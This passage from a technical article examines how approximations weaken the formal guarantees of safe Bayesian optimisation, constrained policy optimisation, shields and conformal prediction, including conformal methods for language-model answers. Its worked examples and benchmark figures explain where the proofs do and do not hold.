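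Applying the 10% allowance to a whole series of trials is also a problem because the method keeps the smallest estimate so far. The risk of error therefore grows with every new estimate, as it does with repeated checks in randomized smoothing. Dividing the allowance among the planned trials would solve this, but the method would then need more random functions and larger norms.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for two, well within the allowed 10%. But Tokmak and colleagues generated these functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the test shows little about robots that behave differently. Their simulations of six control tasks are more informative. The method stayed safe in all six, while SafeOpt with a small guessed norm often violated the limit, for example by crashing a simulated lunar lander. With a large guess, SafeOpt mostly explored very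 little or stopped early.

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm more rigorously. They measure the function on finer and finer grids, calculate the smallest norm compatible with each set of measurements, and extrapolate the trend. Their theory describes how fast these values approach the true norm if the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. But the method requires noise-free measurements, and every setting must be safe to try. It therefore suits copying a complicated controller on a computer, but not tuning a robot whose safe settings are still unknown.

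### The record on real robots

Constant values of β have nonetheless worked in practice. Berkenkamp and colleagues ran 30 experiments on their drone without trying any setting below the safety threshold. They found gains that made the drone respond quickly and smoothly, whereas ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with a combination of gains that makes it unstable. Stenger and colleagues list later uses of SafeOpt and its variants on other drones, rotating machinery, pendulums and legged robots, and conclude that constants can produce usefully cautious behaviour.

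Two other choices may have contributed as much as β to the drone's success. Berkenkamp and colleagues configured the model to assume that performance could be very different after a change of only 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain, which kept its uncertainty high away from tested settings. They also defined safety as a minimum performance, not as the absence of a crash, so the drone might have flown badly at a setting slightly below the threshold without breaking anything.

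We would also expect successful tuning sessions if β = 2 were somewhat unreliable. In the simulations of Fiedler and colleagues, 96% of runs with β = 2 were safe. At that rate, ten teams that each tuned one robot would all succeed about two-thirds of the time, even if the method failed in more than a quarter of sessions on some robots. The 30 drone experiments came from a single session in which each trial depended on the earlier ones, so they aren't 30 independent tests.

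Failures have also occurred on hardware. In 2019, Wischnewski and colleagues reported unsafe trials when they used β = 2 to tune a controller on a race car. Stenger and colleagues attribute these trials to unsuitable settings in the Gaussian process model, the kind of error that would also invalidate a calculated β.

The repaired methods have a much shorter track record so far. Tokmak and colleagues tuned the controller of a real inverted pendulum, which balances a rod upright on a rotating arm. All 30 trials were safe, and the controller's performance improved considerably. Menn and colleagues extended LoSBO to handle several safety limits at once and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving test car, with one lap of a track per trial. The car never left the track or broke any other limit. They describe this as the first real-world use of a LoSBO-type method.

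A constant β may make SafeOpt cautious enough for a robot that can survive an occasional fall. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a method that tolerates a few crashes may even find better settings in such cases, because it can explore less cautiously. But researchers have also applied SafeOpt-type methods to deep brain stimulation, where an unsafe trial could harm a patient. They have no harmless way to test beforehand whether β = 2 is large enough for that patient.

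## Constrained policy optimization and shields: exact updates and known dynamics replaced by estimates

SafeOpt suits a controller with a few adjustable numbers, but a neural network that steers a walking robot has thousands. Such networks usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions, receives rewards and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. To discourage harm, engineers can define a cost, such as 1 for every step in an unsafe place, and require the expected total cost of a run to stay below a limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) enforces this limit by restricting how far each update can change the policy. A shield instead checks every action before the robot carries it out. Both methods come with proofs but usually run on estimates of the quantities in those proofs.

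### A bound on the cost of each new policy

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented CPO as the first general method that limits the cost of every neural network policy produced during training, not only the final one.

The algorithm has to judge a new policy using data from the old one. For each action it estimates a cost advantage, the extra future cost of taking that action compared with the old policy's average choice in the same situation. If the robot kept visiting the same situations, the average advantage of the new policy's actions would give the exact change in cost. But new actions lead to new situations. CPO therefore keeps the two policies close together, and the theorem limits the error that remains:

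expected cost ≤ d + √(2s) · γA/(1−γ)².

Here d is the cost limit and s is the step size, the largest average Kullback–Leibler divergence allowed between the old and new policies. (This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The discount factor γ makes a cost t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. A is the largest change in expected future cost, in any situation, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones.

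With γ = 0.99, s = 0.01 and A = 1, the permitted excess is about 1,400. An A of 1 isn't extreme, since it means one new choice leads to one more unsafe step. For a limit of 25, the theorem then allows an expected cost of about 1,425. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 whatever the robot does, so the theorem adds no information. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and limits between 0.1 and 10. With that γ, the permitted excess for A = 1 is about 5,600.

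The excess is so large because the formula squares 1/(1−γ), which is 100 in the first example. One factor comes from adding up the cost over roughly the next 100 steps. The other arises because small differences between the policies lead the robot into increasingly different situations over those steps.

Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that subtracts the worst-case error from the limit in advance, so that the expected cost never exceeds d. They did not use it because its steps would be too small. For example, if the old policy is 2.5 below the limit and A is 1, even a change with no predicted effect on cost could cover a distance of only about 3 × 10⁻⁸, some 300,000 times less than 0.01. SafeOpt has the same difficulty when a valid β stops it from exploring.

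### The update that CPO actually runs

Solving the update exactly takes too much computation for a neural network, so CPO approximates reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters, and the distance between policies as quadratic. A proposed policy may therefore have a higher cost than the linear approximation predicts, or be further from the old policy than s.

To find the best direction for the update, CPO solves equations of the form Hx = g. The vector g holds the slopes of the reward or the cost, and the matrix H describes how quickly the distance from the old policy grows as the parameters change. In the 2017 experiments, the policy for a simulated humanoid had about 9,000 parameters, so H had about 81 million entries. CPO avoids inverting H by using the conjugate gradient method, which only multiplies H by vectors. Each round improves the current guess along one new direction.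 In exact arithmetic, the method reaches the exact solution after at most as many rounds as there are parameters, but users normally stop it much earlier.

For example, let H be the two-by-two matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, and let g be (1, 0). The first round gives x = (1, 0), and the second gives the exact answer, about (5.26, −4.74). Stopping after one round leaves a large error, but the user can detect it because multiplying H by (1, 0) gives (1, 0.9) instead of g. An approximation that keeps only the diagonal of H also gives (1, 0), but it has no further rounds to correct the error.

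Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, object that no theory limits the error of the linear and quadratic approximations. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that such errors explain poor results in practice. But these approximations, and conjugate gradients, need not weaken the bound on cost, because its proof requires only that the new policy's predicted cost is within the limit and that its distance from the old policy is at most s. CPO checks both conditions after computing an update and shortens the step until they hold, so a poor search direction reduces the reward gained but doesn't weaken the bound.

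The bound fails because CPO makes these checks with estimates. For the humanoid, each update used 50,000 steps of experience in runs of up to 1,000 steps, which can mean as few as 50 runs. If the cost of a run has a standard deviation of 20, the average over 50 runs has a standard error of 2.8, more than a quarter of that task's limit of 10. A second neural network helps estimate the cost advantages, and its errors may not average out. In the more complex tasks, Achiam and colleagues found that one setting of this estimator greatly exaggerated the slope of the cost and led to unsafe steps, so they chose another setting by trial.

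To offset such errors, Achiam and colleagues usually add a safety margin to the cost, the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. But they don't prove that this margin is large enough, so the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm as it runs. It also doesn't cover recovery steps, which CPO takes when the current policy is so far above the limit that no nearby policy satisfies both conditions. An engineer could put a confidence bound on the sampled cost, as randomized smoothing does with votes, but the permitted excess of 1,400 would remain. Approximation therefore removed very little usable assurance in this case, because the exact theorem offered hardly any.

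### Measured costs

In the 2017 experiments, simulated robots ran in circles or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the measured cost close to the limit, but most of the published curves show the padded cost. In a separate test, Achiam and colleagues plotted the true cost, which nearly met the limit when CPO ran without the padding and came closer when it ran with the padding.

Two comparisons are less favourable. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) and *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) both tested CPO in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per run. The table shows CPO's cost in six tasks that appear in both papers.

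| Task | Liu and colleagues: mean (standard deviation) | Belouadah and colleagues: interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 61.1 (87.1) | 28.1 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 35.2 (44.0) | 19.6 |
| Humanoid | 1.7 (6.3) | 18.3 |
| Car, reaching a goal | 29.6 (108.5) | 27.4 |
| Point robot, reaching a goal | 19.4 (41.4) | 26.9 |
| Point robot, pressing buttons | 31.1 (36.4) | 25.0 |

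Liu and colleagues found CPO above the limit in six of their eight tasks. The results of Belouadah and colleagues are closer to 25, perhaps partly because an interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the values. This makes comparisons more stable but removes the worst outcomes, which matter most for safety.

Both papers were written to promote the researchers' own methods, which gave them little reason to get the best out of CPO. The favourable results from 2017 come from CPO's inventors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CPO was still improving on several tasks when training ended. This is a fair defence of its rewards but a weaker one of its costs, since CPO is supposed to keep costs near the limit throughout training.

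None of these results contradicts the theorem, which allows far higher costs. The theorem also applies to discounted total cost, whereas the benchmarks sum cost over a whole run without discounting.

The limit applies only to the expected cost, so a single run can far exceed it. When the point robot tries to reach a goal, its average cost of 19.4 is within the limit, but the standard deviation is 41.4. Since costs can't be negative, these figures imply that at least one of the 500 test runs had a cost above 100.

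### A stricter limit as a safety margin

He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, tested stricter limits with CPO on simulated navigation tasks where they wanted no violations. With a limit of 0, CPO continued to violate the constraint even after training had settled. With a limit of −0.1 the violations nearly stopped, and with −1.0 they stopped, but the reward fell sharply.

Besides adding a margin, a limit below zero makes CPO consider only the constraint in every update, as He and colleagues explain, because no policy can have a negative cost and so CPO never reaches the limit. Negative limits made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty for cost to the reward. The right margin therefore depends on the algorithm, and engineers have to find it by measurement, in simulation if the robot could hurt someone.

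### Shields with a known model

A shield needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. Suppose a delivery robot's risk of an accident must be at most 5% per trip. A shortcut leads onto an icy slope 10% of the time, and even the most careful driving there ends in an accident 30% of the time. The shortcut adds a 3% risk, so the shield allows it. If the shortcut led onto the slope 20% of the time, the risk would be 6% and the shield would block it.

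The shield must also track how much risk the robot has already taken. It treats the 5% as a budget and divides it among the possible outcomes. A robot on the slope gets 30%, the lowest accident risk achievable there. A robot that avoids the slope keeps about 2.2% for later risks, since 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2.2% is about 5%. The shield allows an action only if the average budget after it is no larger than the budget before it. An accident counts as a budget of 100%, so an accident probability above 5% would push the average budget above 5%, which the shield prevents.

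This proof makes no assumption about the policy, so it covers a badly trained neural network as well as a good one and applies from the first step of training. But it requires the correct probabilities.

### Shields with estimated probabilities

If nobody knows how often the shortcut leads onto the slope, an engineer can try it ten times in a simulator and use the share of trials that reach the slope as an estimate. If the true probability is 20%, there is about a 38% chance that at most one of the ten trials reaches the slope. The shield then estimates a risk of at most 3% and allows an action whose real risk is 6%. Training can make such errors matter more, because a policy trained to maximize reward will use a high-reward action whenever the shield wrongly allows it.

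Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restore the guarantee by replacing each estimate with an interval. They use the Clopper–Pearson bounds familiar from randomized smoothing and divide the allowed failure probability among all the transitions in the model. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals. One arrival on the slope in ten trials gives a 95% interval that reaches up to 44.5%, for a possible risk of 13%, so the shield blocks the shortcut. With 20 arrivals in 200 trials, the interval ends at 15% and the risk is at most 4.5%, so the shield allows it. (A real shield would need more trials, because it divides the 5% allowance among many intervals.)

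The resulting guarantee combines two probabilities. In the experiments, all the intervals are correct with at least 95% confidence, and if they are, every policy the shield allows keeps the probability of a violation within the chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, the overall probability of a violation on one trip is at most just under 10%. The two risks behave differently over many trips because a wrong interval affects every trip that relies on the same shield.

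Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in simulations that included a version of the game Pacman. Shields built from single estimates earned high rewards but often missed the required safety level when samples were few, whereas the interval shields met it. With too little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could be built, but with more data the interval shields' rewards approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities. The tests used only 15 runs per policy, with three repetitions. Even 45 runs without a violation would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, so the evidence that these shields are safe comes mainly from the theorem.

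The theorem assumes that a finite number of situations captures everything relevant to safety, and that the engineer samples every action in every situation, including the dangerous ones. This requires a simulator, so the guarantee carries over to a real robot only if the simulator's safety-relevant probabilities are correct. The engineer must also know which transitions are possible, or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have, because no number of trials can prove that an unobserved event is impossible.

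### Why intervals alone are not enough

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of a robot that has no such simulator and must collect its data while it acts. Its shield also assumes the worst case within intervals, but it doesn't keep a budget, so it ignores risks the robot has already taken. It allows an action if some way of continuing would keep the risk over the next 100 steps below 5%. When no action passes, it allows those close to the safest one. The default intervals also have no proved confidence level.

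In a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision, the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of runs despite the 5% threshold. In another task, a robot could take a safe road or a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. With a shield look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the robot took the risky road and 40.1% of runs were unsafe, compared with none at 100 steps. The 5% threshold applied in all these tests, but it did not limit the risk of a whole run.

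### A shield that learns how the robot moves

Robots move continuously, so engineers can't always reduce the situations a robot might face to a finite list. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simple backup controller that can keep the robot inside a known safe region indefinitely. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the robot took it and then handed over to the backup controller. If the prediction, including its uncertainty, stays within the safety limits and ends in the safe region, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over immediately.

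The theorem adds up a small allowed failure probability for each step. For a simulated hopping robot, 0.01% per step over 1,000 steps gives a 90% probability of a safe run. This figure depends on several premises:

- The backup controller must really keep the robot in the safe region. Goodall and Belardinelli derived the hopper's controller from the simulator's own dynamics, which engineers would not have for an unfamiliar robot.
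- The Gaussian process that predicts the robot's movement must have valid error margins, as in SafeOpt. It must learn them from data, and the paper reports safety violations early in training, before the margins were reliable.
- Predictions over many steps must follow a normal distribution closely. Goodall and Belardinelli found that they broadly did in most tasks, but a failure probability of 0.01% depends on the extreme tails, where a small departure matters most.

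The implementation adds approximations that the theorem doesn't cover. It uses sparse Gaussian processes, which summarise the data with a small number of points because the exact calculation takes too long. It also sets the error margin at about 3.7 standard deviations, which is right for a 0.01% chance of crossing one limit at one moment. But the shield checks up to 100 predicted moments, and the robot could cross the limit at any of them. Dividing the 0.01% among them would require a margin of about 4.8 standard deviations, a fairly small increase that would close this gap.

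The measured results are much better than the proof alone would justify. At the end of training, the shield had no violations in any of ten tasks, while CPO's share of safe runs ranged from 90% to 100%. On the hopping robot, however, the shield replaced the learned policy's action with the backup controller's at every step. The backup controller kept the robot upright and earned its 1,000 points, so the lack of violations on that task is evidence for the controller and not for the learned model.

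## Full conformal prediction: refitting for every possible answer replaced by shortcuts

The error margins in SafeOpt and in the learned shield hold only if a statistical model describes the robot well. Conformal prediction, the method behind the weather service's error margins, needs only exchangeability, so its guarantee holds even if the model is badly wrong. Full conformal prediction learns from every known example, but it has to retrain the model for every possible answer for the new example. Practitioners replace the retraining with shortcuts, most of which invalidate the proof. Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber (2026) show in *Approximating full conformal prediction* how to modify a wide class of shortcuts so that the failure rate is at most twice the δ the user asked for.

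### Ranking a candidate answer

Suppose a workshop's last four repairs took 10, 12, 13 and 17 minutes, and the manager wants a range that will contain the next repair time with probability at least 80% (δ = 0.2). The model is an average. To test a candidate, say 20 minutes, the manager adds it to the list, computes the average of all five numbers, 14.4, and scores each number by its distance from that average. The candidate scores 5.6, and the others score 4.4, 2.4, 1.4 and 2.6. The manager rejects 20 because it has the highest score of the five. Testing every possible time this way leaves a range from about 6.3 to 18 minutes.

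The proof concerns the candidate that equals the true time. When the manager tests it, the list contains five real repair times, and the average treats all five alike. If the times are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the manager has at most a one-in-five chance of rejecting the true time. With n known examples, the general rule is to reject a candidate if its score exceeds at least (1−δ)(n+1) of the known examples' scores. The range then contains the true answer with probability at least 1−δ. A poor model makes the range wide but doesn't affect the proof, as long as the order of the examples doesn't influence the model.

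This probability is an average over all the training data a user might have collected. Amann (2025), in *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets*, describes an example by Bian and Barber in which coverage is close to zero for a share δ of training sets. With δ = 0.1, one user in ten could have ranges that nearly always miss the true answer. Amann proves that widening the ranges slightly avoids this in large samples if the scores hardly change when one training example is removed.

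### The cost of an exact answer

For an average, a formula gives the limits of the range directly. Chen, Chun and Barber (2017) note in *Discretized conformal prediction for efficient distribution-free inference* that efficient exact methods also exist for two common types of linear model. For almost any other model, the user has to retrain for each candidate answer, and there are infinitely many candidates when the answer is a number.

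Classification has only a few possible answers, but a common version of the method also leaves out each known example in turn and trains a separate model on the rest. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions* (Abad, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) reports that this version took about five days of processor time to classify 100 test points with 1,000 training examples, even with a simple model.

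Split conformal prediction, the version the weather service used, needs only one round of training. The user trains the model on part of the data, holds out the rest, and ranks the candidate's error among the errors on the held-out examples. Training used neither the held-out examples nor the new one, so the model treats them alike, and coverage is still at least 1−δ.

But the model learns from less data, which usually makes the ranges wider. Abad and colleagues tested a small neural network on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over values of δ from 0 to 0.2. The split version kept an average of 6.6 of the ten classes, compared with 6.1 for their approximation of the full version. A user with plenty of data may find the difference too small to justify a more complicated method.

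### How shortcuts treat the new example differently

The ranking argument holds only if training treats the candidate and the known examples the same way. The usual shortcuts break this condition in different ways.

The crudest shortcut is to leave the candidate answer out when fitting the model. The average of the four known repair times is 13 minutes and the largest error is 4, which gives a range from 9 to 17 minutes, narrower than the exact one. Because the model is fitted to the known examples, its errors on them tend to be smaller than its error on a new example. If a model memorises all the known answers, its errors on them are zero and the range shrinks to a single number.

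An old remedy, the jackknife, measures the error on each of the n known examples with a model trained on the other n−1. But it centres the range on a model trained on all n. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case in which this difference reduces coverage to zero, using a training algorithm that is always less accurate with n examples than with n−1.

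Another shortcut retrains the model only for candidates on a grid and rounds every other candidate to the nearest grid point, but leaves the known answers unrounded. A model flexible enough to reproduce every answer in its training data then has zero error on the known examples, while its error on the candidate is the rounding error. With such a model, the method rejects every candidate that isn't exactly on the grid.

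Chen and colleagues repaired the grid method by rounding all the answers, including the known ones, before training and then measuring the errors on the unrounded answers. Coverage remains at least 1−δ for a fixed grid with any number of points. If the user sets the grid's limits from the known answers, the guarantee falls by at most 2/(n+1), or about two percentage points with 100 examples. A coarse grid makes the ranges wider but still valid, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* also explains. In a simulation with 400 examples, the unrepaired method fell below the 90% target when the grid had few points, but the repaired versions did not. *Computing Full Conformal Prediction Set with Approximate Homotopy* (2019) describes another method, which chooses the grid automatically and, for models with a smooth training loss, produces a range that contains the whole exact one.

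Other shortcuts avoid retraining altogether. A one-step update trains the model on the known examples, then adjusts it slightly towards the candidate, which gives the candidate less influence than full training would. Influence functions use the curvature of the training loss to estimate more carefully how the model would change. The method of Abad and colleagues estimates the effect of adding the candidate and removing the example being scored. When that example is the candidate, the two adjustments cancel, so the candidate's score is exact, while the known examples' scores are approximate.

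For Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty with many sampled parameter settings, the shortcut keeps the settings sampled using the known data and gives more weight to those that fit the candidate answer. These settings were sampled without the candidate, so a candidate far from what the known examples suggest may not fit any of them.

*From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025) replaces retraining with a single pass through a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, which takes the examples as input and predicts their answers. The proof doesn't require these predictions to match those of a retrained model. The ranking argument would apply to the transformer itself, however inaccurate its predictions, if it ignored the order of the examples and treated the candidate like the others.

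### The tournament correction

Bhattacharyya and colleagues keep the shortcut but apply it to a known example as well as to the candidate. Their method tests a candidate as follows:

1. Set aside one known example and train the model properly on the other n−1.
2. Add the candidate and the set-aside example with the same shortcut. For instance, round both answers, take one step towards both, or leave both out.
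3. Score both. The candidate wins if its score is higher.
4. Repeat this for every known example, and reject the candidate if it wins at least (1−δ)(n+1) of the n comparisons.

In the workshop, the manager can test 20 minutes by leaving out both numbers in each comparison. Against 17, the average of the other three times is 11.7, so 20 is 8.3 away and 17 is only 5.3 away. The candidate wins this comparison and the other three, so the manager rejects it. Testing every time in this way gives a range from 6.3 to 18 minutes, the same as the full method. (The two always agree when the model is an average.)

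In the proof, we assume we know the true answer and compare every pair among the n+1 examples. Each comparison treats its two examples identically, so the new example is no more likely than any other to have many wins. We therefore only need to know how many examples can win at least (1−δ)(n+1) comparisons.

Take 99 known examples and δ = 0.1. Each of the 100 examples takes part in 99 comparisons, and the method rejects the new one if it wins at least 90. Suppose k examples reach 90 wins. On average, they win at most half of their k−1 comparisons with one another, so at least one of them fails to win (k−1)/2 or more. An example with 90 wins can have failed only nine times, so k is at most 19. The method therefore rejects the true answer at most 19% of the time. For any n and δ, the same argument gives

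coverage ≥ 1−2δ.

The factor of two arises because each comparison uses a different model, so results can go in circles, as in rock, paper, scissors. In a single ranking of 100 examples, only ten can beat at least 90 others. With circular results, 19 examples can each get 90 wins by beating the other 81 and winning nine of their 18 comparisons with one another.

Barber and colleagues had already proved the same 1−2δ bound for the jackknife+, which predicts the new answer with the n models that each leave out one known example. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) attributes the proof to the symmetry restored by predicting with these models. The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues constructed cases in which the coverage of the jackknife+ comes arbitrarily close to 1−2δ as the data grow. The jackknife+ range always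 contains the range from the leave-out version of the tournament, so the tournament's coverage is no higher in those cases.

Because the loss is at most a known factor, a user can allow for it by choosing a smaller δ. Someone who needs guaranteed coverage of 90% can run the tournament with δ = 0.05, though the ranges will usually be wider than necessary because actual coverage is likely to be close to 95%. Without the correction, no choice of δ between 0 and 1 guarantees any particular coverage for these shortcuts in general.

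### When coverage is close to 1−δ

Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove a stronger result for stable models. Suppose that using the shortcut for one known example, instead of training on it properly, changes the new example's score by more than ε with probability at most ν. If the candidate's score counts as higher in a comparison only when it exceeds the other score by more than 2ε, coverage is at least 1−δ−3√ν.

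The square root makes this condition hard to meet. With δ = 0.1, the result improves on the general 80% only if ν is below about 0.0011. Some models predict the average answer of the five most similar known examples. Leaving out one known example changes such a prediction only if it is among those five, so ε is 0 and ν is 5/n, as Barber and colleagues show. The stability result then guarantees 69% with 1,000 examples, which is below the general 80%, and 87% with 50,000.

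An uncorrected shortcut can have a similar guarantee, but it requires a stronger kind of stability. The shortcut must hardly change the model's error on the example it handles approximately. Flexible models often don't meet this requirement, because training on an example can greatly change the prediction for that example while barely affecting the others. In a simulation with 100 examples and 20 features (input variables), Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the tournament's condition held at much smaller values of ε and ν for all four shortcuts they tried.

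### Computation and measured coverage

The correction generally multiplies the computation by n, the size of the training set. In a test on data from 442 diabetes patients, with a grid of 100 points and a training set of 342 patients, it raised the number of model fits for each new patient from 100 to 34,200.

For grids, the older repair by Chen and colleagues therefore seems better, because it needs only 100 fits and guarantees 1−δ. The tournament may give more accurate models on a coarse grid, because it rounds only two answers in each fit, but it is mainly useful for shortcuts that have no such repair.

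The leave-out version takes less computation because its n models don't depend on the candidate answer, so the user can train them once and reuse them for every new example. Some models, such as ordinary linear regression, don't require n separate fits. A related method by Barber and colleagues divides the data into groups and leaves out one group at a time. With 10,000 examples, ten groups and δ = 0.1, it needs ten fits and guarantees at least 79.8% coverage.

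Bhattacharyya and colleagues used simulations to show how the uncorrected shortcuts can fail. They fitted linear models with 20 to 100 features to 100 training examples and aimed for 90% coverage. With few features, the corrected and uncorrected methods performed similarly. As the number of features approached 100, the coverage of all four uncorrected shortcuts fell far below the target, while the corrected versions stayed close to it.

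The shortcut that leaves the candidate out has coverage of about 81% with 20 features, 59% with 50 and 13% with 90, according to standard formulas for linear regression. The Bayesian shortcut was also hampered by the initial assumption that every coefficient was around 10, when the squares of all the true coefficients added up to only 10. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence of how it would perform with reasonable initial assumptions.

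The diabetes data had only ten features, so the shortcuts should work well there. With a 90% target, the uncorrected grid method covered 88.8% of answers, while the corrected one covered 90.1% with ranges about 2% wider. With an 80% target, the Bayesian shortcut covered 79.9% of answers with or without the correction, and the average range length was the same. The correction barely widened the ranges in these tests, but it took much more computation.

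### Shortcuts that stay close to the exact method

Some researchers try instead to make the approximation error too small to matter much. Abad and colleagues compared the p-values from their influence-function method with the exact ones. A p-value here is the share of examples at least as unusual as the candidate. With 1,000 training examples, the approximate p-values were within 0.001 of the exact ones, or about one place in the ranking. The method cut the computation from five days to less than an hour.

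Coverage would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points if p-values never differed by more than 0.001, but the measured difference is an average over 100 test points, for a simple model and artificial data. Abad and colleagues prove that the approximation improves as the training set grows, though for their preferred version the proof relies on an unproved conjecture. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee coverage for a finite data set. With neural networks, the exact method was too slow to compare with the approximation. On CIFAR-10, the approximation was allowed to fail 20% of the time and failed between 18% and 21% of the time, depending on the model. These rates could easily be off by several points because there were only 100 test images.

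*Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (Cong and Liu, 2026) replaces the n models of the jackknife+ with one model and a formula that estimates the effect of removing each example. On concrete-strength data, both methods had 96.6% coverage, and the approximation took 0.07 seconds instead of 1.7. However, the formula removes each known example only approximately, while the new example was never in the training data, so the two are again treated differently. Cong and Liu prove that coverage approaches at least 1−2δ as the data grow, under assumptions that include normally distributed features, but this does not guarantee any particular coverage for 100 examples.

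Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille (2026), in *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS*, keep the full 1−δ coverage for kernel methods, which predict from similarities between examples. They train one model with an arbitrary answer for the new example and prove a limit on how much each score could change if they retrained it with a given candidate answer instead. They lower the candidate's score and raise the known examples' scores by these limits, and reject the candidate only if its score is still too high. The resulting range contains every answer the full method would keep, so its coverage is at least as high.

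The price is a wider range, but they also limit the extra width. In the simplest version, it is at most

8ρK/(λ(n+1)),

where ρ is the steepest slope of the training loss, K is the largest similarity of any example to itself, and λ is the strength of the penalty on complicated models. If ρ and K are 1, λ is 0.1 and n is 999, the range is at most 0.08 units wider than the exact one.

Where it applies, this method is preferable to the tournament because it needs only one model and doesn't double the allowed failure probability. But its proof requires a convex training loss and a penalty that keeps the model stable, so it doesn't cover ordinary neural networks. The tournament's guarantee does cover them, however inaccurate the shortcut is, but it requires training n of them.

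## Conformal prediction for language models: matched calibration data replaced by what is available

People who use a finished language model seldom need the shortcuts for full conformal prediction, because they don't retrain the model. Split conformal prediction takes little computation once the model has answered a set of calibration questions, so they can run it exactly as the proof describes. But the proof also assumes that the calibration questions are exchangeable with those people will ask later, and that somebody has labelled the answers correctly. Users often can't satisfy these assumptions, because their data comes from a benchmark, another model's output or an automated judge.

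### Answer sets, escalation and filtered claims

A language model can assign a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. Suppose a hospital tests its model on 1,000 past questions, and the model gives the correct option a probability of at least 0.2 on 901 of them. For each new question, the hospital keeps every option to which the model gives at least 0.2. If the old and new questions are exchangeable, the kept options have at least a 90% chance of including the correct one.

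*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) examines a rule that uses such sets to decide when software may act alone. If a set contains exactly one option, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it escalates the question to a person. The 90% guarantee covers all questions together, so it doesn't apply to these actions alone. In the paper's tests, the system acted on 44.6% of questions under normal conditions. The guarantee allows errors on 10% of all questions, and if every error fell within that 44.6%, about 22% of the actions would be wrong.

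Other methods directly limit the error rate among answered questions. They set a confidence threshold below which the system withholds its answer, and guarantee that, with probability at least 1−δ, the error rate of the remaining answers stays within a chosen limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studies when this is possible.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed conformal factuality for free text in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. The method splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. To set the threshold, it finds the lowest cutoff for each calibration answer that removes every false claim, then picks a value high enough for just over 90% of the answers. A new answer then has at least a 90% probability of containing only correct claims. The method raised the share of fully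 correct biographies by GPT-4 from 30% to 80%, and of fully correct maths answers from 75% to 95%, while keeping most of the claims.

An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so a poor confidence score leads to short or empty answers but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. In a chain of reasoning, deleting one step can leave later steps without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as correct.

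### What the guarantee leaves open when its premises hold

As with full conformal prediction, the guaranteed 90% is an average over all the data a user might have collected. With n calibration questions and no ties, this average lies between 1−δ and 1−δ+1/(n+1), as *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) restates. With δ = 0.1 and 100 questions, it is between 90% and 91%.

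However, each user has only one calibration set, and the coverage it gives can be further from 90%. If the questions are independent draws from one source, the true coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k, where k is the rank of the calibration score that sets the threshold. With 100 questions, k is 91, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, and about one user in 18 gets coverage below 85%. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point.

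A stricter threshold protects against an unlucky calibration set. With 100 calibration questions, a user who sets the threshold at the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st gets coverage of at least 90% with about 98% probability, but the answer sets are larger. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts conformal ranges around the grades that language models give to summaries and reasoning, and coverage varied less as the calibration set grew.

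The guarantee also applies only to average coverage across inputs, so the weather service's 90% needn't hold on stormy days. Suppose four-fifths of a health chatbot's questions are in English and one-fifth in Swahili. Coverage of 99% in English and 54% in Swahili would satisfy the guarantee, because the average is 90%. A larger calibration set with the same mix wouldn't help the Swahili speakers, because it would only bring the average closer to 90%.

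### New subjects, new periods and new models

If the share of Swahili questions rises to 60%, the chatbot's overall coverage falls to 72%, even though the model is no worse in either language. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* that such shifts can also raise coverage if easy questions become more common.

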